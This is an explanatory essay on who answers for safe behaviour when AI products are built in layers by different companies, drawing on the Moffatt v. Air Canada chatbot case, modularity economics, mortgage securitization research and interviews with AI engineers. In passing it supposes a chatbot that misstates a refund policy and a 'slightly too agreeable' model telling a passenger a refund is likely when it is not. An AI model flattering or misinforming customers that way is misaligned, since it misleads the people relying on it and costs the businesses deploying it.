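# Who answers for safe behavior when AI products are built in layers by different companies

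## The layers of an AI product and what responsibility for its behavior means

Companies that sell AI products rarely make every part of them. One company trains a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that other companies build products on. A second company may adapt that model to a particular kind of work. An application developer then puts the model into a product, such as a chatbot or a toy, and offers it to users. *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) calls this network of companies, linked by contracts and flows of data, an algorithmic supply chain. Companies closer to the model's training are upstream, and those closer to the user are downstream. When such a product gives a customer bad advice or deletes a client's files, several companies have contributed to the result, and it may be unclear which should answer for it.

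*Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (Brown, 2023), a paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute in London, distinguishes between systems that a company builds in-house, systems that use another company's model through an API, and systems that a supplier builds or adapts for a customer. An integrated company, which makes both the model and the product, has no outside model supplier to blame.

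### From the trained model to the passenger

An airline's customer chatbot is an ordinary product with most of these layers. OpenAI's *Netomi's lessons for scaling agentic systems into the enterprise* (2026), a promotional account of one of its customers, describes one example. OpenAI trains the models GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.2, and Netomi, a start-up, uses them to build customer-service systems for clients that include United Airlines. The chain runs from OpenAI through Netomi and the airline to a passenger who wants, for example, to rebook a cancelled flight.

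At the top of the chain, the model's maker controls the training data, the general habits the model acquires and the requests it refuses by default. It also learns from its own tests where the model tends to fail. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) says that a model developer usually has the best information about the model's limitations but does not know what people will do with it. The developer would not know, for example, that a refund rule differs between domestic and international tickets.

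How much the maker sees after release depends on how it releases the model. A hosted model runs on its maker's or a cloud company's computers, and customers use it over a connection that the host can monitor and cut off. By default, OpenAI keeps logs, which may contain prompts and responses, for up to 30 days to detect abuse. Such terms can be negotiated and can change. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic required business customers to accept 30 days of data retention to use its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. OpenAI was meanwhile testing a system that would send it a narrow safety signal without retaining the customer's data.

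A cloud company that hosts a model also affects what the model's maker can see. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, runs other companies' models on a service called Bedrock. The model makers cannot access the accounts where their models run, according to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*. But AWS now offers certain models only to customers whose settings let it share their data with the model's maker.

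Makers have the least control over open-weight models. Anyone can download such a model's trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behavior, then run and change the model without the maker's knowledge. AWS points out that a standalone copy of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, processes data locally and works independently of DeepSeek's own data collection. DeepSeek can publish a better version, but it cannot repair or withdraw the copies that others already run.

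The next step, which many products skip, is fine-tuning, or further training of an existing model on a smaller set of data to change how it behaves. An airline's supplier might fine-tune a model on old customer conversations so that it picks up the airline's tone and vocabulary. The supplier chooses the examples and can test the model before and after, but the original maker's safety tests covered only the model before fine-tuning. In *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022), Cooper, Laufer and colleagues attribute many problems to the gap between a model designed for general use and the specific use to which someone else puts it. They argue that if the maker never clearly specified the intended uses, the maker may be partly to blame for a bad fit.

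Netomi mostly steers the models through written instructions and surrounding software. The instructions follow patterns that OpenAI recommends and tell the model to look facts up with a tool during a transaction instead of answering from memory. The software checks every tool call before it runs, blocks certain topics, masks personal data and falls back on fixed, known-safe behavior when a request is ambiguous. It also records the model's outputs and tool calls step by step. Netomi probably has the closest view of a single conversation of any company in the chain, since it can compare the passenger's question, the data from the booking system and the final answer.

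The airline supplies the fares, the policies and the booking system, decides what the chatbot may do, and puts its own name on it. It also hears from angry customers. In this chain, Netomi and the airline share the application developer's role, but other airlines divide the work differently. According to Microsoft's *How Azure AI helped Air India reinvent customer service* (2026), Air India's own staff built its chatbot on Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's hosted service for OpenAI's models. That chatbot handles about 40,000 queries a day, with no separate platform company between the airline and the host of the model. A passenger could not tell the two arrangements apart, because both show only a chat window and an answer.

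Engineers call a part of a layered AI product a module if a company can design and replace it separately, as long as it fits an agreed interface. Netomi can send a quick request to GPT-4.1 and a complicated one to GPT-5.2 because both models fit the same interface. In the broad sense that matters for safety, an interface includes the technical format of requests and whatever the companies on either side promise and disclose to each other, such as documents that describe a model's weaknesses, rules on who keeps which logs, and contract terms on who pays for damage. An interface can work perfectly on a technical level and still fail to carry a warning from one company to the next. Economists who study modular industries have worked out what an interface needs to be workable.

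### Four questions inside one word

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used a story about a sea captain to distinguish four senses of "responsible", as Deborah Johnson explains in the encyclopedia entry *Responsibility*. The captain got drunk every night of a voyage and lost his ship with everyone aboard. He had a duty to keep his passengers safe (role responsibility), his drinking caused the loss (causal responsibility), the courts could make him pay (liability responsibility), and he was sane enough to blame (capacity responsibility). Someone can be responsible in one sense but not in another. Under strict liability, for example, a manufacturer pays for the harm from a defective product even if it did everything possible to make the product safe.

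Capacity in Hart's sense concerns a person's state of mind and has little use in sorting out a chain of companies. Knowledge matters much more. Most accounts of moral responsibility, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012), require that a person had some control over the outcome, could have known what might follow, and was free to act otherwise. Putting the two lists together and fitting them to companies gives four questions to ask about any failure:

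- Who could have prevented the harm?
- Who could have noticed it, or seen it coming?
- Who had a duty to act?
- Who bears the cost?

A small Canadian case answered the last two questions for one chatbot. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travelers. The chatbot replied that travelers could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after traveling. The reply linked to the airline's policy page, which ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for two flights, and Air Canada refused a refund.

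In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, ruled mostly in favor of Moffatt, an Air Canada customer. It found that the airline owed its customer a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. It ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages. Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including the chatbot. The tribunal called this a "remarkable submission" because the chatbot was simply part of the airline's website. No software supplier took part in the case, so the decision settles what the airline owed its passenger but not what an airline might recover from the companies behind its software. Air Canada also gave no information about the nature of the chatbot, so the decision is not evidence about foundation models in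 particular.

Now suppose a chatbot built in layers makes the same mistake today. The answer to each question is then a different party. A model maker releases a new version of its hosted model that tends to leave out exceptions when it summarizes a long policy page. The maker could have prevented the harm by testing for this before release. The platform company could have noticed, because its logs hold the full policy page next to the answer that contradicts it. If a court follows the reasoning in *Moffatt*, the airline owes the duty to the passenger. And the passenger bears the cost, unless they are willing to pursue a few hundred dollars for as long as Moffatt did, about fifteen months from the first refund application to the decision.

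Real cases will be messier, because the question about prevention often has several correct answers. Here, the platform company could also have made the chatbot quote the policy word for word, and the airline could have tested the new version on its twenty most common questions. Who bears the cost can also change if the passenger sues or if the airline's contract lets it recover the money from its supplier. Separating the questions still helps show what is wrong with an arrangement. An airline that has the duty but never learns of the model's new behavior is poorly placed to fulfil that duty. Brown makes a similar point about small downstream businesses, which may lack the power, access or capability to deal with every risk, and which need a way to pass a problem back up to the supplier best placed to fix it.

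Responsibility is concentrated when an identifiable party has the means, information and duty to prevent a harm, and faces consequences if it fails. It is diffused when several parties could have prevented the harm, but none clearly had a duty to do so or none had enough information to act.

### The problem of many hands

The difficulty is older than AI. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson named it the problem of many hands: so many officials contribute in so many ways to a government's decisions that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing in 1996. According to Cooper and colleagues, Nissenbaum found many hands at several levels at once: no single person in a company answers for all the decisions, teams write separate modules, and software depends on other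 software and on hardware. The standard example is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s and contributed to three deaths. Software errors, poor testing, a confusing display and weak follow-up of accident reports all contributed, and investigators found it hard to blame any one person. Foundation models complicate the problem further, since a developer who builds on one takes in a component that is already the work of many hands. Cooper and colleagues still consider tracing harms through such components a technical problem that people can solve.

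Thompson consistently held that people can be responsible for an outcome even when many others contributed to it. *Designing Responsibility* (2017) rejects the excuse "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have", because if it clears one person it clears everyone involved, and nobody is responsible for something that people plainly did. A model maker who supplies a careless customer because a rival would have done so is using the same excuse. Thompson proposes appointing particular people in advance to watch for flaws in how an organization works and to correct them or recommend changes, so that everyone knows whom to blame if they do not. He acknowledges the irony that this involves even more people, though with more precisely defined duties. If he is right, the number of companies in a chain matters less than whether someone in it has been given this job.

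### Two hypotheses

In one view of layered AI products, each company assumes another has dealt with safety. The model maker publishes a general-purpose model with rules for its use and expects application developers to fit it to their customers. The application developer has picked a well-known model and assumes it is safe. The airline has hired specialists so that it doesn't have to think about safety. This can happen without anyone being lazy or dishonest. Reed and colleagues give three reasons why a business at the end of the chain may never learn of a risk that others have built in. Suppliers may keep what they know to themselves, probably for commercial reasons. A supplier may not realize that it has created a risk. Or the risk may come from the way several companies' parts interact, and appear only when the product is in use. The third is the most awkward for a modular industry, because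 every company can test its own part properly and still miss the fault. Each company also has an accountability horizon, a limit to how much of the chain it can see beyond its direct partners.

The opposite view starts from how few companies train the best models. Training them takes enormous amounts of data and computing power as well as scarce expertise, and Cobbe and colleagues describe supply chains that are consolidating around a handful of providers. Regulators and injured customers therefore have few companies to approach. A company that hosts its own model can fix it for every product that uses it. If it stops the model from recommending a dangerous drug dose, the correction can reach chatbots run by a pharmacy, an insurer and a toy company without any of them having to rewrite its product. A large model maker can also afford safety staff that a ten-person start-up cannot. The argument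 is weaker for open-weight models, because their makers cannot fix copies already in use. Sharing a model also means that a fault in it can affect every product that uses it.

If the first view is right, investigators should keep finding that several companies could have stopped a failure but none had both the information and a clear duty to act. If the second is right, the answers to the four questions should converge on one company, usually the model's maker. The outcome could also fall in between, with upstream companies gaining the power to prevent harm while downstream companies keep the duty and the cost. Some contracts already come close to this. On Bedrock, AWS may run automated checks for abuse, but under the terms in *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* the customer is responsible for whatever content the model generates.

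## When industries integrate and when they split into modules

An airline that wants a customer chatbot can build one with its own staff, as Air India did, or buy one, as United Airlines did from Netomi. In *The Nature of the Firm* (1937), the economist Ronald Coase asked why companies do anything themselves if they can buy what they need on the market. He answered that using a market has its own costs, because a buyer has to find a supplier, agree on terms and check what arrives. A company takes on a task when organizing it inside costs less than buying it, and stops growing when one more task would cost the same either way.

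For an airline, testing a supplier's chatbot for false or dangerous answers is one of the costs of using the market. The airline can skip the testing but not the supplier's invoice, and when it does, buying looks cheaper than it is.

Coase assumed that work can be divided at convenient points. Carliss Baldwin (2007), in *Where do transactions come from?*, points out that most later economists did the same, and rarely asked why a sale is possible at one point in a production process and not at another. For example, a hospital can easily buy bandages from another company but would struggle to buy the second half of an operation.

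### Integration while a product is not good enough

Clayton Christensen, a professor at Harvard Business School, argued that the best place to divide an industry changes as its product improves. While the product is not yet good enough for its customers, companies compete on performance. Engineers get more performance by designing the parts to suit one another, and a standard interface prevents them from changing some design choices. An integrated company, which controls every critical part, therefore has an advantage. Once the product does more than most customers need, those customers stop paying extra for performance and start to care about price, convenience and fit. Companies can then accept the lower performance that comes with standard interfaces, and specialists can compete to supply each part.

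Both stages can exist at once. Christensen, Verlinden and Westerman concluded in *Disruption, disintegration and the dissipation of differentiability* (2002) that integrated companies will often dominate the most demanding tiers of a large market, while chains of specialists often dominate the less demanding ones.

Christensen's example of the early stage was the mainframe computer, in a passage quoted in *AI Integration and Modularization*, a 2024 Stratechery article by the technology analyst Ben Thompson. Nobody could have been an independent manufacturer of early mainframes, because the machine's design and the way it was manufactured depended on each other. Independent suppliers of operating systems or memory would have had the same problem. According to the 2026 essay *What the PC Revolution Taught Us About AI*, IBM designed everything in its mainframes, from the chips to the terminals,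 and a System/370 cost between $1 million and $10 million.

IBM took the opposite approach with its personal computer of 1981. The team was in a hurry and had a target price of $1,500, so it bought an Intel processor, an operating system from Microsoft and disk drives from other companies. It also published the technical specifications. IBM kept control of one part, the BIOS, a low-level program that sits between the hardware and the operating system. Compaq then legally wrote its own equivalent, and soon many companies were selling computers that ran the same software. Prices fell from about $3,000 in 1982 to under $1,000 in 1992. The Open Group's *Product Architecture* reports that customers for minicomputers, the mid-sized machines of the time, would no longer pay a premium once PCs were good enough for them.

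In 1980, integrated companies such as IBM, DEC and Wang dominated computing. By 2000, such companies had almost vanished, and chips, computers, operating systems and applications each had different leading companies (Baldwin 2017, *Explaining the Vertical-to-Horizontal Transition in the Computer Industry*).

Baldwin explains the change differently from Christensen. In a production line with *N* steps, where step *i* can handle *q*ᵢ units an hour, the capacity of the whole line is

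*Q* = min(*q*₁, *q*₂, …, *q*ₙ).

The slowest step in a production line limits the output of the whole line. This favors integration, because a manager with authority over every step can find the slowest one and fix it. A modular platform instead lets many companies try different versions of a part, and users keep the ones they like best. This choice becomes more valuable as the outcome of each attempt becomes more uncertain.

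Safety fits poorly into the platform model. An application developer benefits from having ten foundation models to choose from only if it can tell which one is safest. If one weak step lets a dangerous answer through and no later check catches it, excellent work at the other steps does not help the user. In that respect a layered AI product is more like a production line, except that often nobody has authority over the whole line.

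The PC also showed that parts can seem interchangeable when they aren't. Many businesses bought an IBM PC mainly to run a spreadsheet called Lotus 1-2-3. To make it fast, its programmers bypassed the BIOS and wrote directly to the screen, which tied the program closely to IBM's hardware. It ran poorly on early copies of the PC that didn't match that hardware exactly. Customers noticed these problems at once, but a chatbot could leave the exceptions out of a refund policy for months before anyone noticed.

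### What an interface between companies needs

The Christensen Institute's *Modularity Theory* gives three conditions for a modular interface. The people on both sides must be able to specify which attributes of a part matter to the whole system, verify those attributes by measuring them, and predict how the parts will interact. If all three conditions hold, it does not matter who makes the part.

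Response time comes close to meeting all three conditions. An airline and its chatbot supplier can agree that 95 out of 100 answers will begin within two seconds. A timer can check this in every conversation without anyone reading the answers. Delays also add up simply. If the model takes one second and the booking system half a second, the passenger waits about a second and a half. If the supplier is too slow, the airline can prove it and ask for its money back.

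Suppose the airline wants a contract under which "the model behaves safely". It first has to specify what that means. The chatbot should not invent refund rules or reveal another passenger's booking, and it should respond sensibly to someone who types that they have chest pains at the gate. The list has no natural end, and the airline may discover a missing item only after something has gone wrong. The right behavior also depends on the product. An airline's chatbot should probably refuse to recommend drug doses, but a pharmacy's chatbot that refused would be useless, so a company that sells one model to both cannot give them the same specification. A clause that forbids "harmful content" leaves the parties to argue later about what counts as harmful.

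Safe behavior is hard to verify even when the definition is precise. Suppose the airline asks the chatbot 1,000 test questions and gets no unsafe answers. After *n* independent tests without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. For 1,000 tests that is 0.3%, or 120 unsafe answers a day for a chatbot that handles 40,000 queries a day, as Air India's does. To bring that limit down to one a day, the airline would need 120,000 tests without a failure. A person or a reliable program would have to judge every answer, and the questions would have to resemble what passengers really ask. The airline would also have to start again whenever the supplier changed the model.

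Prediction may be the hardest of the three. What a model does depends on its instructions, the data it looks up, the tools it can use and any later training. Even fine-tuning for a harmless purpose can weaken safe behavior. *What the PC Revolution Taught Us About AI* argues that companies develop a frontier model's safety training, instructions and connections to tools so closely together that a change to one can affect the others in ways nobody fully predicts. For example, a slightly too agreeable model might tell an airline passenger in a chat window that a refund is likely when it isn't. If the airline then lets the model issue refunds, the same tendency costs the airline money. The model's maker never tested it with this refund tool, and the engineers who built the tool may have tested only whether it pays the correct amount to the correct card.

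An industry can split into modules long before it meets these conditions for every attribute, because it mainly needs to meet them for the attributes that customers compare and suppliers charge for. AI companies can therefore trade across an interface that works very well for speed, price and technical format, while safe behavior remains loosely specified and barely measured. Christensen's theory gives no reason to expect companies to wait until safe behavior is better specified, since specialists gain an advantage once a product is good enough in the ways buyers notice.

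### Design rules and the places where companies trade

Baldwin and Kim Clark, a colleague at Harvard, studied how engineers create places where work can be divided. *Design Rules* (2000), their book, explains that designers split a product into modules by first settling the rules that every part must obey. Each team can then do what it likes inside its own part. In a passage that the web engineer Mark Nottingham quotes, the book describes how designers hide a complicated element from everyone else behind a simple interface.

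A programmer at Netomi can use GPT-5.2 by sending it a short request, without knowing how OpenAI trained it. This makes the model useful to thousands of companies that could never build one. It also means that when the model gives a strange answer, the programmer can see the request and the answer but not what happened in between.

*Where Do Transactions Come From?* (Baldwin and Clark, 2002) extended the theory from engineering to trade, and Baldwin's 2007 article develops it further. Baldwin treats production as a network of tasks, with material, energy and information passing between them. To turn one of these transfers into a sale, people have to define what changes hands, count it and pay for it. This is cheap at what Baldwin calls a thin crossing point, where the transfer is simple, and expensive at a thick one, where people constantly exchange complicated information. Companies therefore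 tend to trade at the boundaries between modules, where the crossing points are thin. The complicated exchanges belong in "transaction-free zones", which are often inside companies.

Hosted models are sold by the token, which is a word or a piece of a word. The token is a very thin crossing point between model maker and customer because the model maker can define it, count how many each customer uses and send a bill. According to *What the PC Revolution Taught Us About AI*, the price of a million tokens from a frontier model fell from roughly $10 in 2023 to about $2.50 by early 2025. Safe behavior has no such unit, and customers pay the same price per token whether the advice is good or dangerous.

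Most of the information that helps prevent harm is complicated. It includes failed tests, odd conversations and an engineer's suspicion that something changed in the last update. At an integrated company, a product engineer can take a strange answer to the people who trained the model. When the model comes from another company, someone first has to decide what to disclose, strip out customers' personal data and perhaps consult a lawyer.

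Baldwin expects companies to use one-off purchases at thin crossing points, and formal contracts or long-term relationships at thicker ones. If that is right, a start-up that buys tokens with a credit card has a relationship with the model's maker that is adequate for buying tokens but too distant for exchanging safety information. Companies can make a thick crossing point thinner by standardizing what passes through it. For example, an agreed format for reporting unsafe answers would let a small customer send a useful warning without knowing anyone at the model's maker.

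According to the mirroring hypothesis, an organization's structure comes to match that of its product. Rebecca Henderson and Kim Clark suggested in 1990 that the way teams share and process information comes to reflect the structure of the product they are designing. Applied to whole industries, the hypothesis implies that modular products lead to separate companies.

The evidence Baldwin reviews is mixed on whether modular design leads industries to split. Modular design allows different companies to own the layers, but it does not make them do so. In a 2006 study of notebook computers, Glenn Hoetker found that companies with more modular products changed suppliers more often but were no more likely to outsource. Baldwin and Clark concluded that modular design was necessary for the breakup of the computer industry but not enough to explain it. Michael Jacobides found that mortgage banking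 split into separate businesses without any dramatic change in the design of its products.

Mirroring would be bad for safety if companies followed it strictly, because each would understand only its own part and nobody would study the faults that arise between parts. Successful companies seem to avoid this. A 2001 study by Stefano Brusoni, Andrea Prencipe and Keith Pavitt found that aircraft engine makers kept expertise in components they bought from others. Baldwin cites this and several related studies as quite conclusive evidence that companies generally "know more than they do".

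An engine maker that understands the control systems it buys can write a sensible specification and recognize a bad part. An airline or a chatbot company could do the same with foundation models by employing a few people who know how to test them, even if it never trains one. This would cost far less than integration. A company with no knowledge of models will have nobody who can question what the supplier tells it.

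### Four technology companies and a forecast

Thompson's 2024 article in Stratechery applied Christensen's theory to the largest technology companies. Google was the integrated one, training its Gemini models on chips it designed, running them in its own data centers and building them into its own products. Gemini 1.5 could take in two million tokens of text at once (its context window), and Thompson thought this almost certainly required Google's infrastructure and model teams to invent things together. Amazon's AWS was at the modular end. It had its own models but focused on offering other companies' models through its Bedrock service.

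Microsoft was somewhere in between. In October 2023 its chief executive, Satya Nadella, described the advantages of building all its AI products around one OpenAI model. A month later OpenAI nearly collapsed. Microsoft then worked harder to make models interchangeable, because it had tied its strategy to a partner it did not control. Meta built mainly for itself and integrated the model with its apps. For example, it designed Llama 3 to be cheap to run, although this made training more expensive. It could also give the model away because it made its money elsewhere.

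Thompson agreed with Christensen about the early stage of an industry but not about what comes next. Christensen had regularly predicted that modular rivals would take Apple's lead in smartphones, but they did not. Thompson's explanation was that splitting a product into modules harms its design and the experience of using it in ways that are hard to measure. He thought business buyers ignore this harm, while consumers care about it and some will pay a large premium to avoid it.

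Thompson was writing about the look and feel of a phone, but the argument applies to safety too. An airline, for example, chooses the chatbot its passengers use. Passengers who distrust the chatbot are unlikely to change airlines over it, whereas people who dislike their phone can buy another. If business buyers overlook whatever they can't measure, they could easily miss that a model costing half as much is slightly less careful.

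For AI, however, Thompson expected the modular side to do well. Models would differ, but customers could still treat them as interchangeable. Most of the value would go to platforms that handle models like processors, so that developers would never need to know what was going on inside.

The forecast has come true for some models and not for others. In Stratechery's *Checking In on AI and the Big Five*, from mid-2025, Thompson himself listed access to leading models as a risk for both Microsoft and Amazon, and companies do not usually worry about access to a commodity. In 2026, *What the PC Revolution Taught Us About AI* reported that older models were getting dramatically cheaper and were good enough for many everyday tasks. But customers rushed to each new frontier model, and prices at the top held relatively steady. Anthropic's data-retention terms from August 2026 also suggest that its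 models were not interchangeable with others, because a company selling an interchangeable product would have found it hard to impose such terms on business customers.

Christensen and colleagues predicted something close to this in 2002. They expected specialists to do well in the undemanding tiers and integrated companies to do well at the top. Netomi uses both tiers, sending some requests to an older model and others to a newer one, although the same company makes both models.

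Standard interfaces are also spreading. Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect models to tools and data, in late 2024. Google followed in April 2025 with the Agent2Agent protocol, which lets AI agents from different companies pass work to each other. These protocols make it much easier to swap models. But a tool that follows the Model Context Protocol will work with a model whether or not the model behaves safely.

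The comparison with processors is weakest here. Processors that follow the same specification give the same answer to the same sum, but two models can score equally well on an airline's test questions and still respond quite differently to a distressed passenger. The airline's purchasing department may see the models as interchangeable even though the choice between them still matters to passengers.

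### What happened to care in mortgage lending

This leaves open whether people take less care when another company bears the consequences. Economists have studied that question closely in US mortgage lending. A lender traditionally kept a loan until the borrower repaid it, and lost money if the borrower could not. With securitization, the lender sells the loan, another company pools it with many others, and investors buy shares in the payments. In the subprime market, which served riskier borrowers, the securitized share of lending rose from under 30% in 1995 to over 80% in 2006.

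Lenders have two kinds of information about a borrower. Hard information, such as a credit score or the size of the loan relative to the house's value, is easy to write into a contract. Soft information, such as a loan officer's judgment of whether the borrower's income is likely to last, takes effort to collect and is difficult to pass on. Investors bought loans based only on hard information, so a lender that expected to sell a loan had little reason to collect soft information.

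In *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?*, Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues (2010) studied loans near a FICO score of 620, where loans became easier to sell. FICO is the standard US credit score, and a higher number means a lower risk. The researchers argued that investors used 620 as a rule-of-thumb cutoff between acceptable and doubtful borrowers. A borrower with a score of 621 is almost the same risk as one with 619, but a lender could sell the 621 borrower's loan more easily. If lenders were equally careful with both borrowers, loans just above the cutoff should have defaulted very slightly less often than those just below it.

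The researchers used more than a million home purchase loans from 2001 to 2006. They fitted a smooth curve to the data on each side of 620 and measured the gap between the two curves at that score. Their main results concerned low-documentation loans, where soft information mattered most because borrowers provided little or no proof of income. More than twice as many securitized loans were just above 620 as just below it. Yet the loans just above 620 defaulted more often within two years. The difference was 10 to 25% of the average default rate of 5%, or about 0.5 to 1.25 extra defaults per hundred loans.

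Visible differences between the loans could not explain the gap. In the 2008 draft of the paper, Keys and colleagues reported that interest rates for 2005 loans differed by only about 0.09 percentage points across the line, on an average of 8.2%. Median household income in the borrowers' neighborhoods differed by $197, on an average of $47,390. They concluded that lenders had screened the easily sold loans less carefully.

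They also examined loans with full documentation, for which the equivalent line was at 600. Again, about twice as many securitized loans appeared above the line as below it, but they found no significant difference in defaults. This fits the theory of interfaces well, because selling the loan did no measurable harm when the buyer could see most of what mattered.

Bubb and Kaufman (2014), in *Securitization and moral hazard*, rejected this reading of the evidence. Moral hazard means taking less care because someone else bears the cost. They traced the line at 620 to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two government-sponsored companies that bought most US mortgages. In 1995 Freddie Mac told lenders to do a basic review of borrowers with credit scores above 660, a comprehensive one between 620 and 660, and a particularly detailed one below 620. The two companies also built these lines into software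 that most lenders used. Lenders would therefore have looked harder at a borrower with a score of 619 than at one with 620, even if both loans were equally easy to sell.

A sudden change in a lender's care at a particular credit score can also make good business sense. In Bubb and Kaufman's model, a closer investigation costs a fraction *c* of the loan and exposes a future defaulter with probability *s*. A borrower with credit score *x* repays with probability *x*, and a defaulter repays nothing. The investigation is worth its cost when (1 − *x*)*s* is greater than *c*, which means when *x* is below 1 − *c*/*s*. If it costs 1% of the loan and catches one defaulter in five, the lender should investigate only borrowers whose chance of default is above 5%. Defaults then jump at the credit score where investigation stops, even though the lender keeps every loan and bears every loss.

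Bubb and Kaufman also found a gap in the data. Keys and colleagues' main dataset contained only securitized loans. The number of such loans depends on two things:

Pr(borrower gets a loan that is later sold) = Pr(borrower gets a loan) × Pr(loan is sold, once made).

A lender's incentive to be careful depends on its chance of selling a loan it has made. The number of securitized loans could double at a credit score of 620 without any change in that chance, just because lenders approved twice as many people at that score.

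To separate the two, Bubb and Kaufman used records that also covered loans the lenders had kept. Among loans from 2003 to 2007 that were small enough for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to buy, the default rate jumped by 3.3 percentage points at a credit score of 620, from a base of 23.2%. Their default rates are higher because they followed the loans for three years. But the share of loans sold fell slightly, by 0.6 points, when it should have risen if investors' rule of thumb explained the jump in defaults. The jumps also continued in 2008 and 2009, after the private market for securitized mortgages had shut down.

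Three of the original researchers, Keys, Seru and Vig, replied in *Lender Screening and the Role of Securitization* (2012), using data on both securitized and bank-held loans. They still found that securitization affected the screening of low-documentation subprime loans, through both the share sold and the time it took to sell them. Lenders had changed their behavior in ways they did not report to investors. The researchers argued that the market served by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac should be studied separately from the private market. Bubb and Kaufman disagreed, having found that at least 18% of the loans in their main sample belonged to both kinds of buyer at different times.

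Bubb and Kaufman have the stronger case about the credit score cutoff at 620. If lenders had their own reason to change their screening there, the 10 to 25% increase in defaults does not measure the effect of selling loans. It is then also a poor basis for estimating how much less careful an AI company would be if it split from its supplier. Their result removes one piece of evidence that securitization did harm, but it does not prove that securitization was harmless.

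The two sides are closer on the remedy. Keys, Seru and Vig found signs that more hard information and closer monitoring of lenders can reduce the problem. Bubb and Kaufman concluded that large buyers could to some extent regulate how lenders screened borrowers. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac wrote detailed rules, supplied the software, audited loans and could force lenders to buy back bad ones. They could also stop doing business with a lender, as Fannie Mae did with the subprime lender New Century in March 2007, although the damage was already well under way.

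In mortgage lending, the companies that bought the loans had more power than the lenders and could demand care from them. In AI, the supplier often has more power. OpenAI can cut off a chatbot company that breaks its rules, but a ten-person chatbot company has little power to make OpenAI accept an audit.

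## What engineers and AI agents do when work is divided

Mortgage lenders had a financial reason to look less closely at borrowers whose loans they could sell. Dividing work can also change what people think their job is, even when nobody gains by taking less care. The evidence comes from interviews with engineers and experiments with AI agents, which are models with software that lets them use tools and act on files.

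### Twenty-seven engineers

For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 people who build AI systems about the harm their work might do. They found participants through public email addresses, their own contacts, paid recruitment services and referrals from other participants. The group included employees of eight companies, from start-ups to multinationals, as well as university researchers and contributors to open-source projects. Participants were spread across four continents, and all but one were men. Most interviews lasted about an hour.

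The participants agreed that AI could do harm, but nearly always thought dealing with it was the job of someone elsewhere in the chain. One researcher far upstream, who had developed a general method for making models more accurate, saw nothing to worry about beyond the ways people can abuse any machine learning. Another participant compared his work to making the equipment that makes pipe, which someone else then turns into gun barrels.

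An engineer in the middle of the chain built a translation demo from existing open-source parts. He did not take full responsibility for the underlying framework because it was open source. He also did not address possible bias in the translations, because the demo was meant to show speed and accuracy and he expected the next engineer to know about bias. He believed final responsibility lay with the client who deployed the service.

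A technical lead at a company that made virtual reality software for defense clients worked much closer to users, but he was still glad to have program managers as a "buffer" and thought he should not be in customer conversations at all.

People gave reasons concerning their power, their competence or their job. Open-source contributors could not control what others did with their code. A designer knew all his current clients but did not expect to keep track of them if he had 10,000. A student building software to detect cancer did not know how the X-ray machine had produced his images, so he could not judge what was wrong with them. One engineer had no working time set aside for responsible AI. At another company, a researcher who talked to customers thought he might have something to add to the ethics assessment, but engineers usually filled it in, and doing so was not his role.

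Some of these are good reasons. The student really did lack the knowledge, and a stricter form would not have given it to him.

A few people did act. One team removed parts of its software that would have made it easy to turn a system that detects faces into one that identifies people. An engineer watched a client's videos of garment workers on shifts from 6 a.m. to 9 p.m. and realized that the system her team was building would report them for resting. She may have been the only person on the team who had watched the videos. The team kept giving the project low priority until the client went away.

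### Located accountability

Many companies give engineers a checklist of everything that could go wrong with an AI system. Widder and Nafus object that this assumes one person can see the whole system and has the power to change it. They prefer located accountability, an idea from the anthropologist Lucy Suchman. In this view, everyone knows only part of the system, so people answer for what they can see and affect, and they build working relationships with others in the chain who know different parts.

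A model card is a short document describing a model's tested abilities and known weaknesses. Usually the maker fills it in once and considers the matter settled. Under located accountability, companies further down the chain would add to it. For example, an airline that found the model misreading dates on tickets would record this for the maker and other customers. Buyers would routinely ask for the card, and contracts could require it.

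Widder and Nafus call this strengthening the interfaces, and they place it between two other options. Companies could keep modular work as it is and define more exactly who does which safety task, or they could reject modularity and build each system with the people it affects. One team that took the second approach, for a patient intake form in North Carolina, met weekly with community health workers for 19 months. Few chatbot companies would do that for a refund assistant, so strengthening the interfaces is more practical, though Widder and Nafus accept that it makes harmful uses harder without fully preventing them. It also depends on neighbors in the chain wanting to talk to each other.

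### How much 27 interviews can show

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who work on AI in industry and found that interview studies had 27 participants on average, so this interview study is a typical size. That is enough to discover fairly common attitudes. If one engineer in ten holds a view, a random sample of 27 has about a 94% chance (1 − 0.9²⁷) of including at least one engineer who holds it.

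Widder and Nafus interviewed 27 people, far too few to measure how common an attitude is. Nearly half brought up privacy laws or similar rules. If that means 13 of the 27, the true share in a large population could be anywhere from about 29% to 67%. Even this range assumes a random sample, and people who refer one another to a study probably think alike. The interviews also don't show whether any product did more harm because an engineer left a question to someone else.

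They also took place before ChatGPT came out. Deng and colleagues found that awareness of responsible AI has grown since then, and that more companies have staff for it. But more than 120 of the 161 papers reported that companies gave this work lower priority than other AI development. Most of the studies concerned older kinds of machine learning, and the reviewers are unsure whether the findings apply to supply chains built on foundation models.

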